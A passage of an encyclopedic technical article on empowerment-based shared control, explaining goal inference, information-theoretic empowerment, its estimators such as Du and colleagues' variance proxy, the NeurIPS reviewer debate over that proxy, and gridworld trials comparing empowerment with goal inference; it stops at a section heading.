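# Empowerment-based shared control in teleoperation and piloting tasks

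## Shared control, goal inference and empowerment

Empowerment-based shared control is a method of helping a person operate a machine such as a drone, a robot arm or a simulated spacecraft. A learned system receives the person's commands and can change them before they reach the machine. Such systems commonly estimate what the person wants and then help bring it about. The empowerment method instead rewards the system for increasing the person's ability to influence what happens next, a quantity that information theory can express in bits. The system is not told the person's goal and does not estimate it. Researchers have tested the method mainly in small simulated worlds and in the video game Lunar Lander, with both human operators and programs standing in for them.

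*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), traces the term "shared control" to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built systems for space operations that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and acted on it. Operators could not steer the robots directly because of time delays and poor perception, and the robots could not work reliably on their own. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, and many researchers now use the two terms interchangeably. Goal inference is one of many techniques in the field. The survey lists 22 of its 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 under intent or goal inference.

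### Pilots and copilots

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that landing a small drone is hard for both people and robots, but for different reasons. The person has to control several kinds of movement at once on a vehicle with unfamiliar dynamics. The robot can learn to fly, but it may not know which landing place is good, especially if that depends on what the person plans to do afterwards.

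The controls add to the difficulty. In an experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food. Their input device had only two axes, so they had to switch between three modes, each of which moved the arm in only some directions. Lunar Lander has a simpler interface but gives the player less time to react. The main engine is on or off and the side thrusters push left, push right or stay off, which makes six possible commands, and the game runs at 50 frames per second. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) attributes the game's difficulty to its dynamics, the fast reactions it demands and this limited set of controls.

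Reddy and colleagues call the person the pilot and the assisting system the copilot. The pilot can also be a program that knows the goal and gives commands in a person's place, which lets researchers run thousands of trials. At each step, the copilot receives the pilot's command and readings of the machine's position and movement, then sends the machine either that command or a different one.

A copilot relies on the pilot's commands for information, but overriding them too often makes later commands worse, because people steer by watching what their last command did. To address this, Reddy and colleagues had the copilot discard the actions it rates as much worse than the best one, then choose the remaining action closest to the pilot's command, so that a competent command goes through unchanged.

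In a shared workspace, by contrast, the person and the assistant act separately in the same environment. Javdani and colleagues also studied this case, with a person wrapping one gift box while a robot stamped another. Du and colleagues simulated an assistant that moves heavy blocks out of a person's way. In this setting, the assistant can change the surroundings but does not alter the person's own movements. In shared control, both parties act on the same machine, so a copilot can increase the pilot's influence by steadying the machine or reduce it by taking over. Results from one setting do not necessarily apply to the other.

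Many of these assistants learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. At each step, the learner is in some *state* (for a lander, its position, speed and tilt), takes an *action* (such as firing the main engine) and receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner adjusts its policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. A copilot's learned behavior therefore depends heavily on what its designer chooses to reward.

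### Goal inference and its two weak points

Goal inference treats the pilot's commands as evidence of their goal. Suppose there is a left and a right landing pad, and the copilot initially gives each a probability of 50 per cent. In its model, a pilot heading for the left pad steers left 80 per cent of the time, and a pilot heading for the right pad steers left 20 per cent of the time. When the pilot steers left, Bayes' rule multiplies each pad's initial probability by the chance of seeing that command, giving 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the left pad and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the right, and then rescales the results to add up to one. The left pad's probability is now 80 per cent. A second left command gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the left pad and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the right, which raises the left pad's probability to 94 per cent. If the pilot then steered right, it would fall back to 80 per cent.

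Many systems don't help until one goal is probable enough. In the feeding experiment, a system of this type assisted for an average of 31 per cent of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold. Javdani and colleagues avoided this wait by building a system that acts on the whole set of probabilities, for example by turning the fork the right way and moving towards all the bites at once. People reached their goals faster and with less joystick input. Goal inference can therefore handle uncertainty between known goals, and its more serious problems come from its assumptions.

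Goal inference is limited by its set of candidate goals. If the pilot wants to land on the flat ground between the two pads, the probabilities of the pads still add up to 100 per cent, and the copilot cannot infer the right goal from any sequence of commands. The designer can add more candidates, but a long list spreads the probability over more goals, so the copilot needs more evidence before any goal stands out.

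The other is the model of how people act. Reddy and colleagues used a simulated pilot that repeats its previous action 85 per cent of the time, as a person with slow reactions might. Suppose the pilot in the example has this habit. After steering left once, the pilot is very likely to do so again whatever the goal, with a probability of 97 per cent for the left pad and 88 per cent for the right. The second steer should therefore raise the probability that the left pad is the goal only from 80 to about 82 per cent, but a copilot with the original model raises it to 94. Even so, Reddy and colleagues found that with this type of pilot, a copilot using Bayesian goal inference did better than one that received the raw commands, because the pilot still behaved enough like an ideal one for the estimates to be accurate. The danger is greater when people depart from the model systematically, since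 further commands then reinforce the mistake.

Even a correct estimate of a person's goal doesn't determine how the assistant should help. Du and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. Both get the person to the far end, but a person being carried no longer controls their own movement.

### Measuring influence in bits

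Empowerment-based methods estimate how much difference the person's actions can make, rather than where the person is going. The precise definition uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be a sequence of actions and S_T the state of the world T steps later. Then

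I(A; S_T) = H(S_T) − H(S_T | A),

that is, the uncertainty about where things will end up, minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. If the actions make no difference, the two terms are equal and the result is zero.

This quantity depends on how the person behaves as well as on the machine. Someone who always presses the left button conveys no information, however responsive the machine is. Empowerment removes the dependence by taking the largest mutual information obtainable under any way of choosing actions. For a starting state s,

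E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_T | s),

where p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. Engineers know this maximum as the capacity of a communication channel, with the actions as the message sent and the later state as the message received. The number of steps T is the *horizon*, and the designer has to choose it. (Some later experiments leave out the maximization and use the person's actual way of acting, which gives what their authors call effective empowerment.)

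Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a machine has two buttons, left and right. If it always obeys, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If it obeys nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite, the person has 0.53 bits. If it obeys only half the time, the person has zero, even though both buttons are still there. An assistant can therefore raise empowerment by giving a person more options or by making the existing ones more reliable. For a pilot struggling with a twitchy vehicle, reliability is likely to matter more.

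Without noise, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S_T | A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S_T). H(S_T) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct reachable states.

For example, a person on a grid of square cells can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put, and a move into a wall has no effect. Over two steps there are 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. Up then left leads to the same cell as left then up, and left then right leads back to the start. From the middle of an open grid, the person can reach 13 cells: the starting cell, its four neighbours, the four diagonal cells and the four cells two steps away in a straight line. From a corner the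 person can reach 6 cells, and with a wall on every side, only the starting cell.

| Starting position | Cells within reach in 1 step | In 2 steps | Empowerment over 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of an open grid | 5 | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 6 | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |
| Walls on all four sides | 1 | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

Suppose the four walls in the last row are blocks, each filling one cell, and someone removes one of them. The person can then reach five cells within two steps, and empowerment rises from 0 to 2.32 bits. The calculation is the same whether the person wants to go to one of these cells or to one much further away, and in this sense the assistance is *goal-agnostic*.

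The grid comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), who introduced empowerment, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. On an open grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps, so five steps give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits of empowerment. Adding a box that cannot move lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks some paths, while a box the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then affect the box's position as well as its own. This gain depends on the agent's sensor registering the box's position. When they removed that information, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere.

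Anyone who computes empowerment therefore has to decide which differences between states count. *Empowerment*, a second paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, illustrates this with the example of turning a page in a book. Turning it with the left hand is the same action as turning it with the right if only the open page matters, but a different action if what the reader feels matters too. In piloting, one might count only a lander's final position, or also its speed and tilt, and the number of bits will differ accordingly.

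Empowerment measures what an agent could do, and the distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate it. An agent that seeks empowerment may value being at the top of a cliff because jumping is one of its options there, and still have no reason to jump. The usual definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent is assumed to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance and not observe the results until the end. *Closed-loop* versions allow for the constant corrections that real pilots make, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that they can never give a lower value than the open-loop definition. The open-loop definition is still used, for example in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), largely because it is far easier to compute.

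### From an agent's own options to another's

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose drive for an artificial agent or a simulated organism, one that would not need redesigning for each new task. They did not have assistance in mind. They summed up the drive as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". One of their examples was the board game Othello, in which players do well to seek positions that leave them many moves.

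Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not go to a state that offers few options, even if someone wants to reach it. In piloting, for example, a spacecraft on the ground has fewer possible futures than one that is hovering, so a copilot that pursued only empowerment would have a reason to avoid landing.

Around the same time, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, used empowerment to express the combined effect of noise, delays and errors on a person's control of a system. According to a later summary by Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. This is encouraging for building assistants based on empowerment, but it concerns how people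 fare under given conditions, not what happens when a machine tries to improve those conditions.

The first worked-out assistants came from video games. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a companion character for a simple dungeon game. The program chose the companion's actions using a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's influence on what the player perceives (0.3) and the companion's own empowerment (0.2). The companion shot enemies who threatened the player and avoided blocking the player's path, although nobody had programmed it to do either.

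The companion looked only two moves ahead, so it ignored attacks that would not kill the player within that time, because they left the player's computed empowerment unchanged. The designers corrected this by making a wounded character's actions less reliable in the companion's model, so that an injury reduced empowerment at once. They also had to exclude the possibility that the player would shoot the companion, because the companion otherwise tended to keep its distance. The evidence consists of a few scenarios that the designers built and judged themselves, and they left the experience of human players to future work.

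Salge and Polani applied the idea to robots working near people. In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from passing but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, so a robot that maximizes this value will move there. It does so only while the person is close enough to the barrier to get past it within the horizon. When the robot is too far away to affect the person, every position it could take has the same value, so the measure gives it no guidance. Salge and Polani present these simulations as proofs of principle and say that real use requires a workable model of what the person can do and perceive, and a horizon long enough to include the consequences that matter. With a short horizon, the measure counts a restriction that benefits people in the long run only as a loss.

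In 2020, Du and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first method to use empowerment successfully with real people in an assistance task. This is a narrower claim than being the first to apply empowerment to human control. Their participants played Lunar Lander with a copilot whose reward included a substitute for empowerment that is easier to compute, the variance of the final positions in randomly simulated flights.

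Du and colleagues introduce the method with the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through door C. A robot that relies on goal inference wrongly infers that the goal is B and opens that door. A robot that considers the person's empowerment opens both B and C, and the person walks through C even though the robot never identified it as the goal.

The robot does not open all four doors because door A is too small for the person to fit through and door D leads to the same place as C. Suppose that each location counts as one state and that the horizon is long enough to reach any of them. With every door shut, the person has one possible location and 0 bits of empowerment. Opening B gives two locations and 1 bit, and opening C as well gives three locations and 1.58 bits. Opening A and D after that adds nothing, because the person can still reach only three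 places. Door D would add empowerment if the state recorded which door the person had used, or if D offered a short cut to a place the person could not otherwise reach within the horizon. If the robot could open only one door, B and C would tie at 1 bit each, and the robot would need an estimate of the person's goal to choose between them.

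## How empowerment becomes a reward for a copilot

A robot with four doors can compare its options by counting the places each one opens up. A copilot that learns by reinforcement learning needs the comparison as a reward, a number for every state it passes through. In AvE, Du and colleagues provide it by adding a term to whatever reward the assistant already has:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp × E_human(s_h).

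Here s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the person's. R_original holds the general parts of the reward, such as a penalty for collisions. E_human(s_h) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state. The empowerment weight c_emp, which is never negative, sets how much this estimate counts. With a weight of zero, the assistant is an ordinary reinforcement learner. In Lunar Lander, too large a weight makes the copilot hover instead of landing.

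The assistant has no model of how the person chooses actions. It treats the person's actions as part of how the environment changes from one step to the next.

In Lunar Lander, only the second term is goal-agnostic. R_original is the task reward for landing at the flagged site. The copilot cannot see the flags, but it keeps the pilot's last 20 commands, which carry information about where the pilot is heading. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues thought this looked like a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance. Du and colleagues write that reinforcement learning in this setting implicitly tries to infer the goal, which supports the reviewer's reading. It does so without a list of candidate goals, so it avoids one weakness of explicit goal inference.

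The copilot needs to calculate empowerment only while it is learning. Afterwards it just follows its policy. But Du and colleagues let their copilots continue learning while people played, so the estimates had to keep up with the game, where a step lasts 20 milliseconds at 50 frames per second.

### Why exact empowerment is too slow

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a table of the probability of every end state for every action sequence. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Lunar Lander has six commands, so ten steps, which last a fifth of a second, allow 6¹⁰ sequences, or about 60 million. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) describes a block world with 12 actions, where a full calculation over 15 steps would have to check 12¹⁵ sequences, or about 15 quadrillion.

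If outcomes are noisy, computing empowerment also requires finding the probability distribution over action sequences that yields the most information. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every sequence the same probability. It then scores each sequence by how much its outcomes differ from the average outcome, raises the probability of high-scoring sequences, and repeats until the estimate of empowerment stops changing.

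Suppose a machine has three buttons: one always moves it left, one always moves it right, and the third moves it either way at random. If someone presses each button a third of the time, the machine goes left and right equally often. The first two buttons score 1 bit each and the random one scores 0, so the estimate, their average, is 0.67 bits. The algorithm then multiplies each button's probability by 2 to the power of its score and rescales the results to add up to one. The new probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raise the estimate to 0.8 bits. The next two rounds give 0.89 and 0.94 bits, and the estimate approaches the true value of 1 bit as the random button's probability falls toward zero.

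Every round goes through the whole table, which is practical only for small problems. A lander's position and speed also vary continuously, so there is no finite table. Monte Carlo integration avoids this problem by estimating the scores from many simulated outcomes of each action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) extended empowerment to continuous states, but still used a fixed set of actions. Salge and colleagues report that all applications of this method had to run off-line, which ruled it out for robots. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) drew the same conclusion about the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with sampled outcomes and proposed a faster replacement.

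Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with neural networks. One of them, the decoder, receives a starting state and an end state and guesses which action sequence led from one to the other. If it can guess well, the actions must have affected the outcome. In symbols,

I(A; S_T | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | S_T, s)],

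where E[…] is an average over many trials and q is the probability that the decoder gives to the sequence that really occurred. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*. It never exceeds the mutual information, and it equals it when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right.

When a person presses the two buttons of a perfectly responsive machine equally often, H(A | s) is 1 bit. A perfect decoder gives the button that was pressed a probability of 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the bound is also 1 bit. A half-trained decoder that gives that button a probability of 0.7 lowers the bound to 1 + log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.49 bits, although the machine is just as responsive.

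Once the networks are trained, an estimate takes a single pass through one of them, so training is the demanding part. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, describe variational bounds as often biased, unstable in training and dependent on large numbers of samples. They compared two variational methods with their own. All three learned to keep a ball in the middle of a box, where it has most room to move, but only their own consistently learned to balance a pendulum upright. Earlier, *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) had reported a variational method that reliably swung up a pendulum, in an experiment where the equations of motion were known. An estimator that needs many samples is poorly suited to a copilot that trains with a person, because the copilot has only a few dozen flights to learn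 from.

Another shortcut treats the machine as roughly linear over the horizon. The end state is then a matrix times the action sequence, plus noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a gain σᵢ that expresses how strongly control effort moves the machine that way. With the noise scaled to a variance of 1, empowerment is

E = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢPᵢ),

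where the efforts Pᵢ may not add up to more than a limit P. A procedure known as *water-filling* finds the best split. It puts effort into the direction with the highest gain first and turns to the others as the returns diminish. Both the limit and the noise are necessary, because with unlimited effort or no noise, the pilot could distinguish infinitely many outcomes and empowerment would be infinite.

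*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) derived an efficient way to compute empowerment for linear systems with Gaussian noise. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) applied water-filling to a simplified description of the system learned by a neural network. Du and colleagues knew of both but judged the available estimators too demanding for reinforcement learning with people, so they used two substitutes that required less computation.

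### Counting end states

Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Du and colleagues use this in the gridworld, where an assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. The assistant simulates 1,000 trajectories from the current arrangement, counts the distinct arrangements of person and blocks at the end, and takes the logarithm. It assumes the person can move into any free neighbouring cell.

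The method adapts the sparse sampling used in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), which applied it to a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. The paper describes sparse sampling as simpler and much faster to compute than the established method in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible result.

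The count misses any reachable state that no sampled trajectory ends in. From the middle of an open grid, 13 cells are within two steps. Ten random trajectories find about seven of them on average, which gives roughly 2.8 bits instead of 3.70, while 1,000 almost certainly find them all. Over longer horizons, the sample size also limits the estimate, because 1,000 trajectories can end in at most 1,000 different states, which corresponds to 9.97 bits.

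Counting distinct end states does not work for a lander, because its position varies continuously and two random flights practically never end in exactly the same place. Ten flights would give ten distinct end states from almost any starting state, so the count would not help identify which starting state was better.

### Measuring how far end states spread

For continuous control, Du and colleagues therefore measure how widely the end states scatter. Their variance proxy works as follows:

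1. Start a simulation from the machine's current state.
2. Give random commands for T steps and record the end state.
3. Go back to the starting state and repeat until there are N end states.
4. Put the end states into one list of numbers and compute its variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

For Lunar Lander, N is 10 and the end states are the lander's final positions. Their variance replaces E_human in the reward.

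This estimator takes far less computation than the others because it needs no table, no network to train and no search for the best distribution over actions. But it requires a simulator that can start from any state, which a video game provides. For a physical drone, the designer would first have to build or learn a model of how it flies.

Leaving out the search means underestimating how far a pilot could get by steering steadily, because random commands partly cancel each other out. If each command moves a machine one unit left or right, 100 random commands typically leave it about 10 units from the start, while 100 commands in the same direction take it 100 units away.

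The published steps also send the random commands straight to the simulated machine, with no copilot to change them. The proxy therefore measures how responsive the lander is in a given state, not how many of the pilot's commands get through. A copilot that ignored the pilot would receive the same bonus as one that obeyed, provided both held the lander in the same position.

If the software follows the last step literally, it puts horizontal and vertical positions into one list, so the variance also reflects differences between the two coordinates. For example, if every flight ended at the same point, 0 units across and 10 units up, the list would contain equal numbers of zeros and tens and have a variance of 25, even though the end states were identical. Computing the variance of each coordinate separately would avoid this.

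### Where variance and empowerment disagree

The table has small cases on a line that show how far the two measures can diverge. The end states in each row are equally likely.

| End states | What decides between them | Variance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, +5 | The pilot's commands | 25 | 1 bit |
| −3, −2, −1, 0, +1, +2, +3 | The pilot's commands | 4 | 2.81 bits |
| −5, +5 | Noise alone | 25 | 0 bits |

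The pilot in the second row can choose among seven outcomes and has almost three times the empowerment of the pilot in the first row, but less than a sixth of the variance. Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment depends on how many the pilot can tell apart and bring about. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres also multiplies the variance by 10,000 without changing the empowerment in bits, so a value of c_emp that works for one machine is little help in choosing one for another.

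Noise causes the difference between the first and third rows. The proxy gives both the same value, although the pilot in the third row has no influence. Mutual information avoids this mistake because, unlike the proxy, it subtracts H(S_T | A), the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

Du and colleagues say that their proxy assumes *homogeneous noise*, that is, equal noise in every state, because unequal noise can make it rank states wrongly. Suppose that the effects of the commands and of the noise both follow bell curves, with variances V and N. The end states then have a total variance of V + N, and the mutual information is ½ log₂((V + N) / N). If N is 1 everywhere, a state with a total variance of 4 gives 1 bit and a state with a total variance of 16 gives 2 bits. The proxy gets these amounts wrong but ranks the states correctly. If the noise in one gusty area instead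 has a variance of 16 and the commands have no effect there, the total is again 16, and the proxy rates this area as highly as the state that gives 2 bits.

Using variance as a proxy for empowerment also requires a high *signal-to-noise ratio*, meaning that the commands affect the outcome much more than the noise does. Suppose the noise has a variance of 100 everywhere, and the commands add 1 in one state and 4 in another, for total variances of 101 and 104. The pilot has about four times as much empowerment in the second state, but the proxy is only 3 per cent higher. A variance estimated from ten flights is typically off by almost half, so a 3 per cent difference is too small to detect reliably.

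A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues illustrated the danger with a powered wheelchair that tries to empower its occupant. Using a pedestrian crossing almost certainly leads to the other side of the street, while jaywalking has many possible outcomes. The reviewer asked what a wheelchair that relied on the proxy would do. By the logic of the third row, it would favour jaywalking, because the traffic spreads out the end states. The reviewer also noted that sparse sampling seemed to apply only to deterministic worlds, and that Du and colleagues had not mentioned such a limit for their own version. In their later text, they list the noise assumptions and acknowledge that the proxy is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

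### The pendulum and the reviewers

The main direct evidence for the proxy comes from a pendulum, a common test for empowerment estimators because the correct pattern of empowerment is known. Du and colleagues plotted the variance proxy for each combination of angle and speed next to the known empowerment values over a long horizon. Both plots peak where the pendulum stands upright, since a small push there can send it either way. Both are comparatively low where the pendulum has too little energy to swing over the top. The plots match in shape but not in value, which is enough for a reward if c_emp can correct the scale.

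The test favours the proxy. A simulated pendulum has no gusts or traffic to make some states noisier than others, so the comparison cannot reveal the proxy's most important weakness. The "known" landscape also depends on the simulation's settings. Salge and colleagues found that with a stronger motor, an additional ridge of high empowerment appears around the pendulum's lower resting position, and an agent that maximizes empowerment may then stay there.

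The Gaussian formula explains the change. Suppose one state has a single direction with a gain of 8, and another has two directions with gains of 4 each. With an effort limit of 0.25, the first state has more empowerment (0.79 bits against 0.58), but with a limit of 4, the second has more (3.17 bits against 2.52). A strong motor can use both directions, while a weak one gains more by putting its effort into the best one. The proxy limits effort only through the range of random commands, so matching one landscape does not guarantee that it will match the others.

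Du and colleagues also ran their gridworld trials with the proxy instead of the count, and the success rate fell by at most one percentage point.

Three of the four reviewers wanted the paper to examine the proxy's properties and limits more closely. One of them also thought it was too strong to call the method an application of empowerment, given the gap between the proxy and the original definition. Another wrote that the proxy "feels like an engineering solution" and wanted a comparison with true empowerment values. The fourth reviewer objected that the paper used results from the Lunar Lander experiment to support the empowerment method in general, even though that experiment used only the proxy. The objection is sound, because the Lunar Lander trials test whether a reward for spreading out the end states helps a pilot, while the gridworld trials test something close to the formal definition.

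Du and colleagues replied that for real-time assistance, they "strongly prioritize computational efficiency over the numerical accuracy" of the estimate. They added the pendulum and gridworld comparisons and left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work. Two reviewers were largely satisfied. A third lowered the paper's score slightly because the new approach still lacked a rigorous examination, and the fourth wrote that the response had not dealt with the points raised. All four nevertheless agreed to accept the paper. The meta-review lists the simple test environments and the noise assumptions among the paper's clear limitations.

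The argument for using a fast estimator depends on how much the copilots learned while flying with people. Each copilot had 500 practice flights with a simulated pilot before it flew 50 with a person, and one reviewer doubted that it learned anything in those 50. If it learned nothing, Du and colleagues could have trained it in advance with a slower, more accurate estimator.

### Faster estimators since 2020

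Zhao and colleagues, including Pieter Abbeel and Stas Tiomkin from the AvE team, published their alternative about a month after the first version of AvE. A neural network learns from recorded movements to represent states and action sequences so that the linear formula approximately holds, and water-filling then computes empowerment. The method needs no equations of motion and can work from camera images. Its empowerment landscape for the pendulum came close to the analytical one, and its estimates varied less between training runs than those of the variational methods. It was tested on machines that controlled themselves, without a pilot.

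Most work on assistants instead uses effective empowerment, which leaves out the maximization over ways of acting. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that recent methods approximate this quantity. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, for example, estimates it with contrastive learning, which trains networks to tell real pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones.

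*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, October 2026) adds empowerment to a controller that simulates many possible action sequences at every step, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. Earlier empowerment controllers estimated empowerment around a trajectory with no control input, then worked out which action would increase it. This required second derivatives of the equations of motion, whose calculation is demanding and often unstable. Chung and colleagues instead calculate empowerment along each candidate plan, which needs only first derivatives and which they consider better suited to real-time use.

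The controller's objective has the same form as the AvE reward, adding a weighted empowerment term to a task term. The task was to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright, with a reward only when it was nearly upright. With the task term alone, the controller failed on all three pendulum systems. On a pole attached to a moving cart, one version of the controller kept the pole upright 76 per cent of the time with empowerment alone and 99 per cent with both terms. On a double pendulum, empowerment alone never exceeded 3 per cent. Adding the task term raised this to 86 per cent in the best version, but two of the four versions remained at zero.

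The method still needs many parallel simulations, especially for complex machines, and is very sensitive to the horizon. A longer horizon does not reliably improve the result, and Chung and colleagues know of no general way to choose the horizon. Their experiments were also simulations in which the controller increased its own influence over the machine. A copilot would instead have to estimate the pilot's influence, including how its own changes to the pilot's commands affect that influence.

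## Gridworld trials against goal inference

Du and colleagues compared empowerment directly with goal inference on a small grid before moving on to Lunar Lander. On such a grid, an assistant can estimate empowerment by counting, which avoids the problems of continuous estimators. The grid task involves a shared workspace rather than shared control.

### The task

A simulated person always tries to take the step that brings them closer to a goal cell. The blocks on the grid are too heavy for the person to move, but the assistant can move a block into any free cell next to it. The assistant sees where the person and the blocks are, but not where the goal is. A trial fails if the person has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

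Du and colleagues simulated a range of layouts and reported two. Both start with the person trapped, which is when a person needs help most. In one, the person is in a randomly chosen corner with two blocks closing off the exits. In the other, the person is at the centre with a block on each of the four sides. The centre of a grid has the highest empowerment and a corner has the lowest. They ran 100 trials of each scenario with randomly placed goals.

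The empowerment assistant rates each arrangement by its number of simulated end states. The goal-inference assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after each of the person's actions. Du and colleagues varied whether its list of candidates held every cell or only two, and whether the list included the true goal. This gives three distinct versions, because a list of every cell always includes the true goal, and the two versions with that list have identical results. An oracle that knows the goal serves as a standard for the other assistants.

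### Results

*Human-Centric Reward Design*, Du's 2023 doctoral thesis, gives the experiment's full results, with separate figures for the variance proxy. The mean step counts include only successful trials.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
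| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

When goal inference had a short list of candidate goals that included the true one, it succeeded every time and needed fewer steps than empowerment. Du and colleagues recommend it for such cases. With a long list, or one that omitted the true goal, it failed in about a tenth of the corner trials and about half of the centre trials. The empowerment assistant had no failures.

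With 100 trials per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. An assistant with a true success rate of 50 per cent would usually score between 40 and 60, so we can't tell from these results whether a long list is worse than a wrong one. The gap between 90 and 100 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, although a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

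The proxy was almost as reliable as the count but slower, taking 68 per cent more steps in the corner and 40 per cent more in the centre. Du explains that the proxy's inaccuracy can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal, which is also how goal inference fails.

### How a block ends up on the goal

Suppose the person is trapped at the centre and wants to reach the cell diagonally up and to the right. The assistant wrongly infers that the goal is at the top edge, directly above the person. To open the way, it has to move the block above the person left or right. Both directions look equally good, because neither leaves the block in the way to the top edge. It moves the block to the right, onto the true goal.

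The person steps up into the gap, which fits the assistant's mistaken belief. The goal is now the next cell to the right, but a block is on it, so the person stops. The assistant has already cleared the path to the top edge and has no reason to do anything else. As Du and colleagues describe it, the person waits beside the block and can give no more information about the goal, and the two remain stuck until time runs out.

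The layout helps to explain why this happened so much more often in the centre. Myers and colleagues, who later reran the task with more blocks, illustrate it on a 5 × 5 grid. On a grid of that size, the four blocks around the centre can reach 8 of the 20 free cells in a single move, while the two blocks in a corner can reach only 3 of 22. If the goal is equally likely to be in any free cell, the chance that a block can reach it on the first move is 40 per cent in the centre and 14 per cent in the corner. These are not predicted failure rates, because the assistant won't cover every goal it can reach and can cover others later, but the figure is higher for the centre, as it was in the results.

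### Why empowerment tends to free the goal

In the example, the person stands one cell above the centre, with the misplaced block to the right and the three other blocks still around the centre. On a 5 × 5 grid, the person can reach 7 cells within two steps, including their own, which gives 2.81 bits of empowerment. If the assistant moves the misplaced block one cell further right, the person can reach 8 cells, or 3 bits. This move also frees the goal, and the person steps onto it.

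Moving any of the other three blocks outwards would also raise the count to 8, so the assistant might do that first. But once those blocks are out of the way, the one on the goal still reduces the person's empowerment, so moving it still helps. The assistant doesn't have to know that the cell is the goal or why the person has stopped.

On their project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues write that AvE avoids the failure because blocking the person would reduce their empowerment. This is true of blocks near the person, but if the goal is too far away to reach within the horizon, putting a block on it doesn't change the person's empowerment, so the assistant has no reason to avoid doing so. The block reduces empowerment only when the person comes close. An empowerment objective is therefore better at undoing the mistake than at preventing it, which may account for some of the extra steps.

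Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid assistant that would switch from goal inference to empowerment when the person is stuck. It would need to detect this. The obvious sign is that the person has stopped moving, which the goal-inference assistant in the trial evidently did not use.

### What the step counts leave out

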